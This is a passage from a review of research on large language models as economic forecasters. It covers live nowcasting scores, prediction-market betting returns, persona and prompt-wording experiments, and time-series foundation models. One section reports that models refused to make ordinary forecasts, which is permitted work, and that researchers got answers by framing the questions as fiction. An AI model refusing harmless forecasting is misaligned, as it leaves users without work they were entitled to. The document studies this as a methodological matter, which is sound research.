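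GPT-5 beat the consensus on production (+0.057) and Qwen3-235B beat it on housing (+0.060). No agent beat it on demand and prices, where GPT-5 came closest at −0.003. All the labor scores were within 0.03 of zero. Averaged over the four agents, CPI, retail sales and the PCE price index accounted for 87% of the shortfall against the consensus.

One reason is that the consensus left little room for improvement on inflation. It missed CPI by at most 0.1 percentage points in four of the five months and matched the PCE price index exactly in four of five. For production and housing, Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents benefit from data that arrive between official releases, such as weekly mortgage applications. But not every agent led in both groups. GPT-5 scored −0.021 on housing and Qwen3-235B scored −0.001 on production, so an agent's success in one group did not reliably predict its success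 in another.

### The plain forecast errors

The paper also plots ordinary forecast errors for the February and March 2026 releases, relative to each indicator's average size. Every agent was more accurate than the consensus on payrolls, and by the time of the release every agent had also become more accurate on producer prices and the ISM services index. The same was typically true of the housing series, because the agents kept updating their forecasts while the consensus barely moved. No agent was more accurate than the consensus on CPI, the PCE price index, consumer spending or retail sales, and none was materially more accurate on GDP or durable goods orders.

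The two measures can give different results. The agents' payroll nowcasts had smaller errors than the consensus in February and March, but their average contribution to the LiveMacro score over the full period was slightly negative. This is partly because the two results cover different months. An accurate nowcast can also lower the score if stocks happen to move the wrong way after the release.

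The agents made their worst shared errors when a series suddenly changed direction. The table shows their final nowcasts for three such releases, in percent change from the month before.

| Release | Published | Consensus | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods orders, February | −1.4 | −1.2 | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.50 | +0.89 |
| Industrial production, March | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.30 | +0.19 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
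| Retail sales, March | +1.7 | +1.4 | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

The consensus also missed the fall in industrial production, but it was close on the other two. The agents seem to have extended the recent trend. Since all four were wrong in the same direction each time, averaging their forecasts would not have helped much.

Some large errors were made by only one agent. Claude's last nowcast for growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 4.24%, compared with a consensus of 2.8% and a published figure of 1.4%. For January housing starts, GPT-5's nowcast was an annual rate of 1.26 million and Claude's was 1.48 million. The published figure was 1.49 million.

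### Betting against the crowd

The second score, LiveBetting, comes from simulated bets at the prices on Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on future events. For an inflation release, each contract covers a range of possible figures and pays \$1 if the official one falls in that range. Every hour, the simulation bets \$1 on the range that contains the agent's current nowcast. At a price of $p$ dollars this buys $1/p$ contracts, so the average return on $N$ bets is

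$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau=1}^{N} \frac{w_\tau}{p_\tau} - 1$$

where $w_\tau$ is 1 if the bet made in hour $\tau$ wins and 0 if it loses. A correct bet at 11 cents returns about \$9, and one at 99 cents returns almost nothing beyond the stake. The score therefore favors a forecaster who is right before the other traders are.

The results cover the February and March 2026 figures for inflation and unemployment, and first-quarter GDP growth. All four agents made money on GDP. The New York Fed's nowcast did best, followed by the two Qwen models and Claude, which narrowly beat the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow. GPT-5 finished behind GDPNow, and the St. Louis Fed's nowcast lost money.

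On inflation the professionals were clearly ahead:

| Forecaster | Return on CPI bets |
|---|---|
| Cleveland Fed | +91.5% |
| Bloomberg consensus | +44.2% |
| Qwen3-80B | +11.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.0% |
| GPT-5 | −40.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −72.0% |

Claude had the highest return on bets about unemployment. GPT-5 lost money, though less than the Chicago Fed's nowcast did. Both Qwen models and the Bloomberg consensus lost every bet. Qwen3-235B lost because it kept forecasting 3.9% while the actual rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. The consensus lost even though it was usually close, because a near miss in this kind of betting loses the whole stake.

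Although the bets were placed hourly, these results rest on only five official figures. For four days around the start of March, the New York Fed's nowcast fell in the range that eventually won. Those 110 bets, bought at an average price of 11 cents, earned about eight times their stake. A small revision in the final GDP figure could have made them lose everything. The rankings also conflict with those based on the LiveMacro score, in which GPT-5 came first and Qwen3-80B last.

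### Did the agents copy the consensus?

The agents could search for the consensus, and were prompted to look for information including "trackers" and "expert consensus". Zhao and colleagues checked in three ways whether the agents had copied the consensus.

First, they measured how far each nowcast was from the consensus. Just before the release, the median gap was 0.42 of a typical surprise, and a quarter of the final nowcasts were at least one typical surprise away. The gap didn't shrink steadily as the release approached. Second, they compared daily changes in the agents' nowcasts of CPI and GDP with changes in the consensus and the Fed nowcasts. If the agents were copying, these changes should match closely, but the median correlation was only 0.11 in absolute value, and half of the correlations were negative. Third, they found that GPT-5 made its largest revisions within a day of a Fed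 update no more often than expected by chance.

GPT-5's explanations are consistent with this. Of the 9,430 sources it cited for nowcasts of June to August 2026, 62% were official statistical sites, while two sites that publish consensus forecasts made up 5%. The explanations often included calculations, and 93% of the 652 that the researchers checked were correct. But in 70% of the cases with both a checked calculation and a forecast, the forecast differed from the calculated figure. In one case, GPT-5 calculated the level of GDP from a growth rate of 1.3% and then lowered the result slightly because of "mixed signals".

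These checks rule out wholesale copying, but an agent could still have started from the consensus and adjusted it. Zhao and colleagues argue that the agents could not retrieve the Bloomberg consensus because Bloomberg sells it through its terminals. For a later experiment, however, the researchers themselves took the Bloomberg consensus from the public calendar on Investing.com, one of the sites that GPT-5 cited.

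### The April 2026 revision

Hourly nowcasts show when an agent's estimate changes. The main example is CPI inflation for March 2026, which rose to 3.3% after gasoline prices jumped 21% in a month. GPT-5's nowcasts were mostly well below 3% in early April and moved up to about 3% on April 8, two days before the release.

Zhao and colleagues connect the change to two events that day. At 10:30 a.m. a government report showed that US gasoline inventories had fallen by 1.59 million barrels, compared with an expected 1.40 million. At 2 p.m. the Federal Reserve published the minutes of its March meeting, which warned that inflation might turn out higher than expected. The researchers also checked whether the size of the revision was plausible. Gasoline makes up about 2.9% of the CPI, so raising the inflation nowcast by 0.3 points through gasoline alone requires expecting gasoline inflation to be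 about 10 points higher:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.029} \approx 10$$

Gasoline actually cost 18.9% more than a year earlier, so an adjustment of that size was reasonable.

The timing is suggestive, but the researchers did not record what GPT-5 searched for or read in those hours. Other forecasters had also predicted the rise earlier, as the table shows. The second column is the median of each agent's hourly nowcasts from April 2 to 7.

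| Agent | Median, April 2–7 (%) | Final nowcast (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50 | 3.30 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65 | 3.42 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.10 | 3.20 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65 | 2.70 | −0.60 |

Qwen3-235B was already at 3.1% before either event. Polymarket's traders were nearly certain that March inflation would be at least 2.8% while GPT-5 was still forecasting 2.5%. The Cleveland Fed's 128 bets, all on that winning range, earned only \$1.70 in total, which implies an average price of about 99 cents. GPT-5's final nowcast was exactly right, but it reflected information that the market already had. A score that uses only the final nowcast doesn't measure this delay.

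### Why a team of agents did better

In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of improving an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One gave it a financial analysis plug-in, without the paid data subscriptions that some of the plug-in's tools need. In the other, one agent researched each figure, a second checked it independently, and a third combined their estimates. The scores cover releases from July 9 to August 7, with each predicted surprise expressed as a multiple of that indicator's usual surprise.

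| Forecaster | LiveMacro score | Average size of predicted surprise | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, plain prompt | −0.080 | 0.97 | 38% |
| Claude with financial plug-in | −0.055 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Team of Claude agents | +0.020 | 0.26 | 54% |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | −0.118 | 0.81 | 54% |
| Automatic ARIMA | −0.611 | 1.60 | 38% |

The actual surprises averaged 0.62, so the plain prompt's were too large and the team's were too small. To see why being too small was an advantage, take a true surprise of $s$ and a predicted one of $\hat{s}$. The consensus predicts zero, so its squared error is $s^2$. The gain from departing from it is

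$$s^2 - (s - \hat{s})^2 = \hat{s}\,(2s - \hat{s})$$

With a true surprise of 0.6, a prediction of 0.3 has a gain of 0.36 − 0.09 = +0.27. A prediction of −0.3, which is the same size in the wrong direction, has one of 0.36 − 0.81 = −0.45. Mistakes therefore cost more than successes earn, and the imbalance grows with the size of the prediction:

| Size of predicted surprise | Gain if direction is right | Gain if direction is wrong | Share right needed to match the consensus |
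|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.11 | −0.13 | 54% |
| 0.3 | +0.27 | −0.45 | 63% |
| 0.6 | +0.36 | −1.08 | 75% |
| 1.0 | +0.20 | −2.20 | 92% |

A forecaster who is right only slightly more than half the time should stay close to the consensus. GPT-5 and the team got the direction right equally often, but GPT-5 predicted surprises three times as large as the team's and scored much lower.

This example simplifies the paper's score, which weights each surprise by its effect on stocks and compares the result with actual stock returns. The exact condition has a similar form. Let $\kappa$ be the size of the predicted returns relative to the actual ones, and $\phi$ the correlation between them, calculated without subtracting their averages. The score is positive only if

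$$\kappa < 2\phi$$

The team met the condition, with $\kappa$ at 0.10 and $\phi$ at 0.25. The plain prompt did not, with $\kappa$ at 0.34 and $\phi$ at −0.08. Smaller predictions would have made its score less negative but never positive, because they would still have pointed the wrong way slightly more than the right way. The team's positive score therefore depended on predictions that were both smaller and more accurate in direction.

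The team's forecasts may be more restrained because they combine two estimates, and the result usually falls between them. But the team also did far more work, averaging 173 searches and about fifteen minutes per run. The experiment doesn't show whether the second agent's checking helped or whether averaging several plain answers would have done as well.

One month of releases is also too little data to be conclusive. The team's lead over the plain prompt was 0.100, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.093 to +0.209, which includes zero. The lead was statistically significant on a second score, which replaces actual stock returns with the returns that the published surprises would normally cause. The plug-in roughly halved the errors on the indicators that move stocks most but increased them on the rest, and its improvement was not significant on either score.

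GPT-5's −0.118 is a reason to be cautious about the earlier tie. The model matched the consensus over the winter and spring, but its squared error was about 27% higher than the consensus in the summer. None of the models in the paper is from 2026, so newer ones may do better, but it would take many months of data releases to tell a real improvement from luck.

### Other evidence from new data

LiveMacroEval and the GPT-4 Turbo test cover only the United States, where economic news is plentiful and easy to find online. There is little evidence from elsewhere. The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* presents its trial as a demonstration and draws no firm conclusions. Iadisernia and Camassa's simulation of the European Central Bank's survey includes only a few rounds from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

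General forecasting benchmarks partly cover economics. ForecastBench, for example, generates some of its live questions from FRED, a large database of economic statistics, according to Epoch AI. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed prediction-market questions from March to May 2026. They found that research tools improved the forecasts of all twelve models they tested, but all twelve still trailed the market.

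An older model can be tested over a longer period after its training data ends. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026), in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, a Bank of England working paper, used GPT-3.5 Turbo because its training text ended in September 2021, before UK inflation surged. They gave it information similar to what households had and compared its answers with the Bank's household survey and official statistics. A surge is a harder test than the fairly calm months in which GPT-4 Turbo made its live forecasts. But answering as households do is a different goal from forecasting accurately, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old.

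## How much do the contents and wording of the prompt matter?

GPT-4 Turbo did badly in its live inflation test partly because its prompt contained no recent figures. Besides supplying figures, researchers can assign the model a role or reword the question, for example by asking for a growth rate instead of a level. They need to test each change separately, because if they change the data, role and wording together, they can't tell which made the difference. The most detailed tests come from two studies that used LLMs to imitate the US and euro area surveys of professional forecasters.

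### Simulating the US survey

In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) built personas from the real members of the US panel. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the forecasts anonymously but thanks most panelists by name on its website. The researchers looked up the named panelists and recorded details such as their education, employer, job title and country of origin.

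For each quarter from 1999 to 2023, they gave these biographies to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini one at a time. Each prompt also contained the economic data available at the time and the real panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. They instructed the model to forecast as the person described and to use no later information. The table compares the MAE of the simulated panel's median with that of the human median.

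| Series | Simulated, current quarter | Human, current quarter | Simulated, four quarters ahead | Human, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP ($ billion) | 91 | 126 | 524 | 568 |
| Unemployment rate (points) | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Inflation, annualized (points) | 1.84 | 1.98 | 2.03 | 2.06 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate (points) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 1.15 | 1.21 |

The simulated panel did best on GDP and unemployment, where it beat the human median in 63% to 81% of surveys, depending on the series and horizon. But nearly all of the quarters covered came before GPT-4o mini's knowledge cutoff in October 2023.

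Hansen and colleagues ran a separate test on 2024. Its current-quarter results are implausibly accurate. The simulated panel's average error was zero for seven components of GDP and \$0.12 billion for GDP itself, in an economy of about \$23 trillion. The model could not have memorized these figures, so the data in the prompt most likely already included them.

The forecasts for one quarter ahead look more normal. For these, the simulated panel had a lower error than the human panel for 16 of 22 series in the backtest but for only 7 of 22 in 2024. None of the differences in 2024 was statistically significant, as there were only a few quarters of outcomes. Hansen and colleagues also report that the best simulated forecasters generally beat the best humans that year, but the researchers picked the best ones after the outcomes were known, which someone using the forecasts at the time could not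 have done.

### Removing one input at a time

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, the researchers removed the biography, then the real-time data as well, and finally the past SPF medians too. The table shows each shortened prompt's MAE as a multiple of the full prompt's.

| What the prompt contained | Real GDP, current quarter | Real GDP, four quarters ahead | Unemployment, current quarter | Unemployment, four quarters ahead |
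|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography, data and past SPF medians | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data and past SPF medians | 1.15 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Past SPF medians only | 1.37 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| None of these | 7.57 | 1.53 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

Errors for real GDP rose by 4–15% when the prompt left out the biographies and by 8–37% when it also left out the real-time data. The paper reports an increase of 53–757% after the last step, but the largest error was 7.57 times as large, which is an increase of 657%.

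Hansen and colleagues interpret this jump as evidence that the model draws on human judgment. They write a human forecast as

$$h_t = f(x_t, z_t) + \Delta_t$$

where $x_t$ is the published data, $z_t$ is what forecasters know beyond the data, such as private information and intuition, and $\Delta_t$ is their error. An LLM cannot observe $z_t$, but last quarter's median forecast contains traces of it. On this view, the model keeps the human insight and filters out some of the human error.

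The inputs may simply have helped by giving the model the current level of GDP. With the full prompt, its average GDP error was \$91 billion for the current quarter and \$524 billion for four quarters ahead. Without any inputs, the errors were about \$690 billion and \$800 billion. A forecaster who knows the current level of GDP should do far better on this quarter than on next year. Without inputs, the model did badly on both, probably because it lacked that level. The past SPF medians supply it, though they may also contain other insight.

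A prompt with the real-time data and no SPF medians would separate the two explanations, but none of the four prompts has that combination. The 657% therefore shows that the model needs some figures to start from, which published data might provide just as well. It doesn't show how much the model relies on human forecasts. If it relies on them heavily, a simulated panel can't replace the survey, because the panel would need new human forecasts every quarter. Hansen and colleagues recommend using LLMs alongside human forecasters.

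When the prompt gave only the date and the name of the series, the model's error for current-quarter unemployment was still about 0.35 points, compared with 0.38 for professionals who had all the data. The obvious explanation is that the model remembered the figures. Hansen and colleagues argue against this because the model was much worse at recalling figures than at forecasting them. For real GDP, its recall error was 38 times as large as its forecasting error. But that gap appears mainly in series measured in dollars or numbers of jobs. For unemployment, the recall error was only 3% larger than the forecasting error, and for the Treasury bill rate it was 9% smaller.

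More data can also make a forecast worse. For real consumer spending in the current quarter, the simulated panel's average error was \$1,393 billion, against \$91 billion for the humans, even though the simulated panel was closer in 73% of surveys. A few very large misses must account for the high average. Without the biographies and the real-time data, the error fell to about \$100 billion. Perhaps some of the supplied figures used a different base year from the outcomes. The errors for the GDP price index suggest a similar problem, since both panels appear to miss by about 22 points on an index that averages 92, and professional forecasters would not be that far off.

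### Two thousand personas with the same opinion

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, ran a larger test of personas on the ECB's survey. They started with a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of imaginary experts. They kept the experts who dealt with the euro area, knew about monetary policy and had no strong opinions, then removed near-duplicates, which left 2,368 personas.

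GPT-4o answered as each of these personas in 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to mid-2025. Every prompt included the date, the latest economic figures, the previous round's median forecasts and the full text of the ECB's latest monetary policy statement. As a control, the researchers ran the same prompt 100 times per round without a persona.

The table shows the results for forecasts of the current calendar year, in percentage points. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the forecasts within a typical round.

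| Series | Simulated MAE, 2013–23 | Human MAE, 2013–23 | Simulated MAE, 2024–25 | Human MAE, 2024–25 | Simulated spread | Human spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Core inflation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.170 |
| GDP growth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.183 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.047 | 0.194 |

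The two panels were about equally accurate, both before and after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. The later period is a weak test, however, because it has at most six survey rounds, and the four rounds held in 2024 all covered the same annual figures. The prompt also contained the previous human medians, so a model that copied them with small changes would score close to the human panel in any period.

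The personas had no detectable effect on accuracy. The average errors with and without a persona differed by at most 0.01 points, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.31). The distributions of errors were also statistically indistinguishable.

The personas barely changed the forecasts. In a typical round, at least half the personas gave identical inflation forecasts for the current year. The spread of forecasts differed most from the human panel's for long-term unemployment, where it was 0.024 points, compared with 0.582 for the humans. Because GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 1, some of even this small spread may be random variation between answers to the same prompt.

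So a panel of this kind gains little accuracy from its size. If the errors of any two personas have a correlation of 0.95, the formula for averaging correlated forecasts implies that the average of all 2,368 has a typical error only about 2.5% smaller than a single persona's. The spread of the personas' forecasts also doesn't indicate how much real economists disagree.

### Reconciling the two findings on personas

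Iadisernia and Camassa note that their result partly conflicts with the US study, in which errors rose when the biographies were removed. The conflict is smaller than it looks because the 4–15% increase for US GDP was not statistically significant, nor were the changes for most other series. For current-quarter inflation, removing the biographies lowered the error by 10%.

Both studies also gave the model the previous quarter's median forecasts. This left a persona little to add, because details such as where an economist studied give little reason to depart from the median of dozens of professional forecasts. Neither study removed the role altogether, so they tested only whether a detailed biography adds anything to a job title. The US prompt without a biography still included a line placing the model on the SPF panel, and the ECB prompt kept a similar one.

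The remaining differences between the studies could have shifted the results in either direction. The US personas were real people, and GPT-4o mini may have read some of their published commentary. The European personas were fictional, and the filter for neutrality had removed those most likely to disagree, such as an economist described as optimistic about growth. The studies also used different models. A median of dozens of answers is steadier than a single answer, so a fair control needs many runs without a persona, as in the ECB study.

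The two studies give little reason to expect biographies to improve accuracy when the prompt already contains good data and a recent consensus. They don't rule out that a persona could change a forecast.

### Giving a forecaster memories of the 1970s

A persona has more influence when it gives the model a way to interpret the evidence. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, tested this on the US inflation surge of 2021, which almost all professional forecasters missed. The "experienced" persona was an economist who had worked since the early 1970s and remembered the oil embargo and the high inflation that followed. The "young" persona had started in the mid-2000s, after two decades of low inflation. A neutral prompt mentioned no career.

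Stevanović asked Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o to forecast inflation in every month of 2021 that was not yet in the data. He gave them the same instructions and data with each persona, using the figures available in January, April, July and October 2021, and ran each combination of persona and date five times per model.

The experienced persona always predicted higher inflation than the young one, and the neutral prompt's forecasts fell in between. In January, the experienced persona's forecast for average inflation that year was 3.87% and the young one's was 2.42%. The actual figure was 6.93%. The young persona's forecast was close to the real SPF panel's February forecast of 2.48%.

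The explanations show how the same figures led to different forecasts. The experienced persona saw the 25% growth in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation. The young one dismissed it because money growth had not led to inflation after 2008. They also disagreed about whether supply disruptions would have lasting effects.

Both models had trained on text from after 2021, so the accuracy of these forecasts proves nothing. Stevanović is interested in the gap between the personas instead. Suppose persona $i$'s average forecast is

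$$\hat{\pi}^{\,i} = \mu^i + \lambda^i$$

where $\mu^i$ is the forecast without hindsight and $\lambda^i$ is the effect of hindsight. If hindsight affects the experienced persona ($E$) and the young one ($Y$) equally, it cancels out:

$$\hat{\pi}^{E} - \hat{\pi}^{Y} = \mu^E - \mu^Y$$

Hindsight may not affect different prompts equally. Many articles about 2021 compare it with the 1970s, so a prompt that mentions the oil embargo could lead the model to draw on text that also describes what happened in 2021. Stevanović acknowledges this possibility but thinks it unlikely, partly because the gap narrowed from 1.70 points in April to 0.38 in October. Hindsight would be the same in every month, while real forecasters would converge as they learned from new data.

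But some of the narrowing occurred because the data already covered nine months of the year by October, so the personas could disagree only about the other three. To adjust for this, the last column below divides the total disagreement by the number of months left to forecast.

| Data available | Experienced (%) | Young (%) | Gap in annual average (points) | Months left to forecast | Average gap in those months (points) |
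|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 3.87 | 2.42 | 1.45 | 12 | 1.45 |
| April 2021 | 5.33 | 3.63 | 1.70 | 9 | 2.27 |
| October 2021 | 6.08 | 5.70 | 0.38 | 3 | 1.52 |

The monthly forecasts confirm that in October the personas disagreed about the remaining months as much as they had in January. For December, the experienced persona predicted 5.2% and the young one 3.5%. The narrowing is therefore weak evidence against unequal hindsight. The neutral prompt is somewhat better evidence, because it produced higher forecasts than the young persona without mentioning the 1970s.

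The experiment shows that a persona can move an inflation forecast by more than a percentage point, but this helps only if the forecaster chooses the right persona beforehand. Memories of the 1970s were useful in 2021 because inflation surged again, but they would have been misleading after 2008, when the young persona would have been right to dismiss money growth.

### Simulated households

Some researchers want an LLM to reproduce the public's expectations, including the mistakes. In *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models*, Zarifhonarvar (2025) created 7,580 personas with the age, sex, education, income and other characteristics of real participants in the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, answered the survey's inflation questions as these personas.

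In the study's experiment, ten groups of simulated people forecast inflation twice. Between the two forecasts, one group received nothing, and another received an irrelevant fact, the size of the US population, to check whether any new sentence would change the answers. The other eight received economic information, such as the current mortgage rate, recent inflation or official projections.

Some models predicted higher inflation than occurred, as households tend to. Including official inflation projections in the prompt changed the answers, though by different amounts in different models. Demographic details in the prompt also changed the answers, and some of the resulting biases resembled those in household surveys. In an additional experiment, models answering as Republicans predicted higher inflation than those answering as Democrats when a Democrat was president, which also happens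 in real surveys.

These personas had more effect than the ECB ones, perhaps because their first answers did not start from a professional consensus. Training text also contains plenty of material on how different groups see the economy, which makes an LLM good at producing plausible household answers. But it may be repeating published survey findings. Anesti and colleagues note that most simulated inflation surveys cover periods within the model's training data.

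The results also depended on the model, with personas' answers generally varying less in proprietary models than in open ones. Zarifhonarvar suggests that a central bank could test announcements on simulated households before publishing them. The bank would first need to check that the same announcement works better across models, and that real households respond in the same way.

### Different ways of asking for the same number

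Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, compared different wordings of the forecasting task. The models received 2020 to 2023 figures from an index of job postings on the website Indeed, divided into 55 sectors. They then forecast the index for 2024 and 2025, years after their knowledge cutoffs.

With one prompt, the model had to give future values of the index. With another, it had to list events that might affect hiring and then give the values. With a third, it also had to list events, but had to give the forecast as multipliers, so that 1.05 meant a 5% rise from the previous period. The table shows the RMSE in index points, calculated from the published squared errors.

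| Method | Quarterly forecasts | Annual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last three values | 22.9 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, values | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, events then values | 36.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, events then multipliers | 460 trillion | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, values | 40.8 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, events then values | 42.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, events then multipliers | 57.5 | 140.1 |

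Osborn and colleagues had expected multipliers to make forecasts smoother, but mistakes compound because each forecast is the previous one times a new multiplier. Overestimating every multiplier by 5% makes the forecast 48% too high after eight quarters. An error of 460 trillion requires much larger mistakes, such as those caused by misreading the format. If a model writes 105 instead of 1.05 eight times in a row, an index that starts at 100 reaches about 1.5 quintillion.

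With GPT-4o mini, the same wording gave the best annual forecasts and the worst quarterly ones. Listing events first made little difference to either. For quarterly forecasts, no prompt in the study beat a simple average of the last three values.

The study also compared seven personas, using the prompt that asked for values. For quarterly forecasts, the RMSE ranged from 36.5 for a "unified researcher", described as a principal analyst at a top research firm, to 52.9 for an AI researcher. A human resources manager did best on annual forecasts but was among the worst on a separate set of short-term forecasts of AI-related jobs.

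Osborn and colleagues conclude that practical roles produce more reliable forecasts than speculative ones. But the role descriptions also contained forecasting advice. The human resources manager's description included an instruction to "cap implausible year-over-year spikes", and the economist's included one to smooth the forecasts. Any gain could come from that advice, which doesn't need a job title to work. Osborn and colleagues also argue that prompting matters more than the size of the model. Their results don't support this, because the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a quarterly RMSE of about 807 with the plainest prompt.

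### Forecasts disguised as stories

Models sometimes refuse to predict the future but will write fiction about it. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, used fiction prompts in mid-2023 to get forecasts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training text then ended in September 2021. One prompt asked for a scene in which Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 listing the past year's monthly inflation and unemployment rates. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times per model.

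The choice of speaker in the prompt affected GPT-4's forecasts. When the speaker was an unnamed professor giving a lecture, GPT-4 rarely got inflation right. When the speaker was Powell, its inflation figures were on average similar to consumers' expectations in the University of Michigan's survey, though further from actual inflation. The actual unemployment rates fell within the range of answers GPT-4 gave as Powell.

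Another version of the prompt first told the model that Russia had invaded Ukraine. Powell's inflation figures became lower and less accurate, although the information should have helped, since the war raised energy prices. The unemployment figures also became less accurate.

For economic data, Pham and Cunningham's experiment can't support their conclusion that stories make the models better forecasters. The models refused to answer the direct question, so there was no direct forecast to compare with the story's. Having the right answer somewhere among 100 varied ones is also weak evidence of forecasting skill. In the French GDP backtest, where the models usually did answer directly, stories mainly prevented refusals.

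In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) made the missing comparison between a direct prompt and a story prompt, using newer models. The questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and covered politics, economics, sports and other topics. Their outcomes all came after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Both prompts included the same news summaries. The direct prompt asked for a probability, while the story prompt had the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome on the day it became known.

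Lu's story prompt, in which two experts look back on an event, made 11 of 12 models less accurate. For OpenAI's o3, the average squared error of the probabilities rose from 0.135 to 0.199. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. One likely reason is that characters looking back on an event state what happened, while a forecaster should admit doubt. Lu also wrote in the prompt that the experts are never wrong, because otherwise they sometimes discussed their own mistakes. Most of the questions were not about economic statistics, but this test is better evidence about the effect of stories than a comparison of story answers with refusals.

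### What a study should report

Running one prompt many times gives a precise estimate of what that prompt produces, but not necessarily a good forecast. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, Ghenis ran story prompts about the US economy in 2025 with either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump as the winner of the 2024 election, 500 times per model and measure. GPT-4o's forecast of GDP per person was \$388 higher with Harris, and Grok's was \$802 higher. With so many runs, chance is an unlikely explanation for these gaps, but the experiment did not test accuracy, so it can't show whether either model is right about the candidates' policies.

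Wording adds a kind of variation that repetition can't remove. Suppose forecasts differ between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$, and between runs of the same wording with a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$. The average over $W$ wordings with $R$ runs each then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{WR}$$

Suppose forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.3 points between wordings ($\sigma_w$) and 0.6 points between runs of the same wording ($\sigma_r$). The average of a hundred runs of one wording then has a standard deviation of 0.31 points. Averaging ten runs of each of ten wordings reduces it to 0.11 with the same number of runs. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the wordings share, such as those from a mistaken assumption about the economy.

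Researchers who try several wordings may be tempted to report only the best one. If ten prompts are equally good and their measured errors differ by chance with a standard deviation of 5%, the best will look about 8% better than average. To avoid this, researchers can choose the prompt using one set of outcomes and test it on another, or report the results for every wording they tried.

Researchers should also report how they handled refusals and extreme answers. In Lu's test, the DeepSeek models did not answer nine questions about China and Taiwan, so their scores cover a slightly different set of questions. Hansen and colleagues limited extreme forecasts before calculating errors. Osborn and colleagues did not, and for GPT-4o mini's quarterly multipliers, the average squared error has 30 digits while the median squared error is about 1,600. Either figure alone would give readers the wrong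 impression of the prompt.

Before the first outcome of a live test is known, the researcher can publish the exact prompt, the model version, the number of runs and the rule for combining the answers. If the prompt has to change later, because a model is withdrawn or a data source closes, the researcher should score the forecasts from before and after the change separately.

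## Do purpose-built models and text-based indicators do better than prompting?

A chatbot's forecast can change with the wording of the question. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by training a model directly on numbers, or by using an LLM only to score text and then forecasting from the scores with an ordinary regression. The main studies of these methods did not test a prompted chatbot on the same data, so any comparison with prompting is indirect.

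### How a time-series foundation model forecasts

The earliest way to forecast a series with an LLM was to put its past values in a prompt. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, consider this a poor method, mainly because LLMs' training data contained few real time series. Despite the paper's title, they test time-series foundation models, trained on large collections of numerical series.

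These models first put every series on a similar scale, so that an unemployment rate of 4% and a payroll count in the millions can go through the same network. If $M$ is a typical value in the series' history and $S$ measures its spread, each value $x_t$ becomes

$$\tilde{x}_t = \frac{x_t - M}{S}$$

The model then turns the values into tokens. Carriero and colleagues illustrate two methods with the series 4.7, 4.76, 6.8, 7.2, 6.1. Quantization sorts each value into a numbered bin. With bins one unit wide, starting at 4, the series becomes 1, 1, 3, 4, 3. The difference between 4.7 and 4.76 disappears, but real models lose less detail because they use many more bins. Patching cuts the series into short windows, such as (4.7, 4.76, 6.8) and (7.2, 6.1), and the network converts each window into an embedding without rounding the values. Amazon's original Chronos used bins, while Google's TimesFM,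 Salesforce's Moirai and the newer Chronos-2 use patches.

From here the process resembles text generation. During pre-training, the model predicts missing or future parts of many series, and the training software adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. A user can then supply a new series and get a forecast for the next $h$ periods:

$$(\hat{y}_{T+1}, \dots, \hat{y}_{T+h}) = f_{\hat\theta}(y_1, \dots, y_T)$$

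Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting because the parameters $\hat\theta$ stay fixed. An economist who forecasts payrolls with an autoregression has to estimate its coefficients from past payrolls. A foundation model's parameters come mostly from series in other fields, so the method relies on trends, cycles and reversals looking similar across fields.

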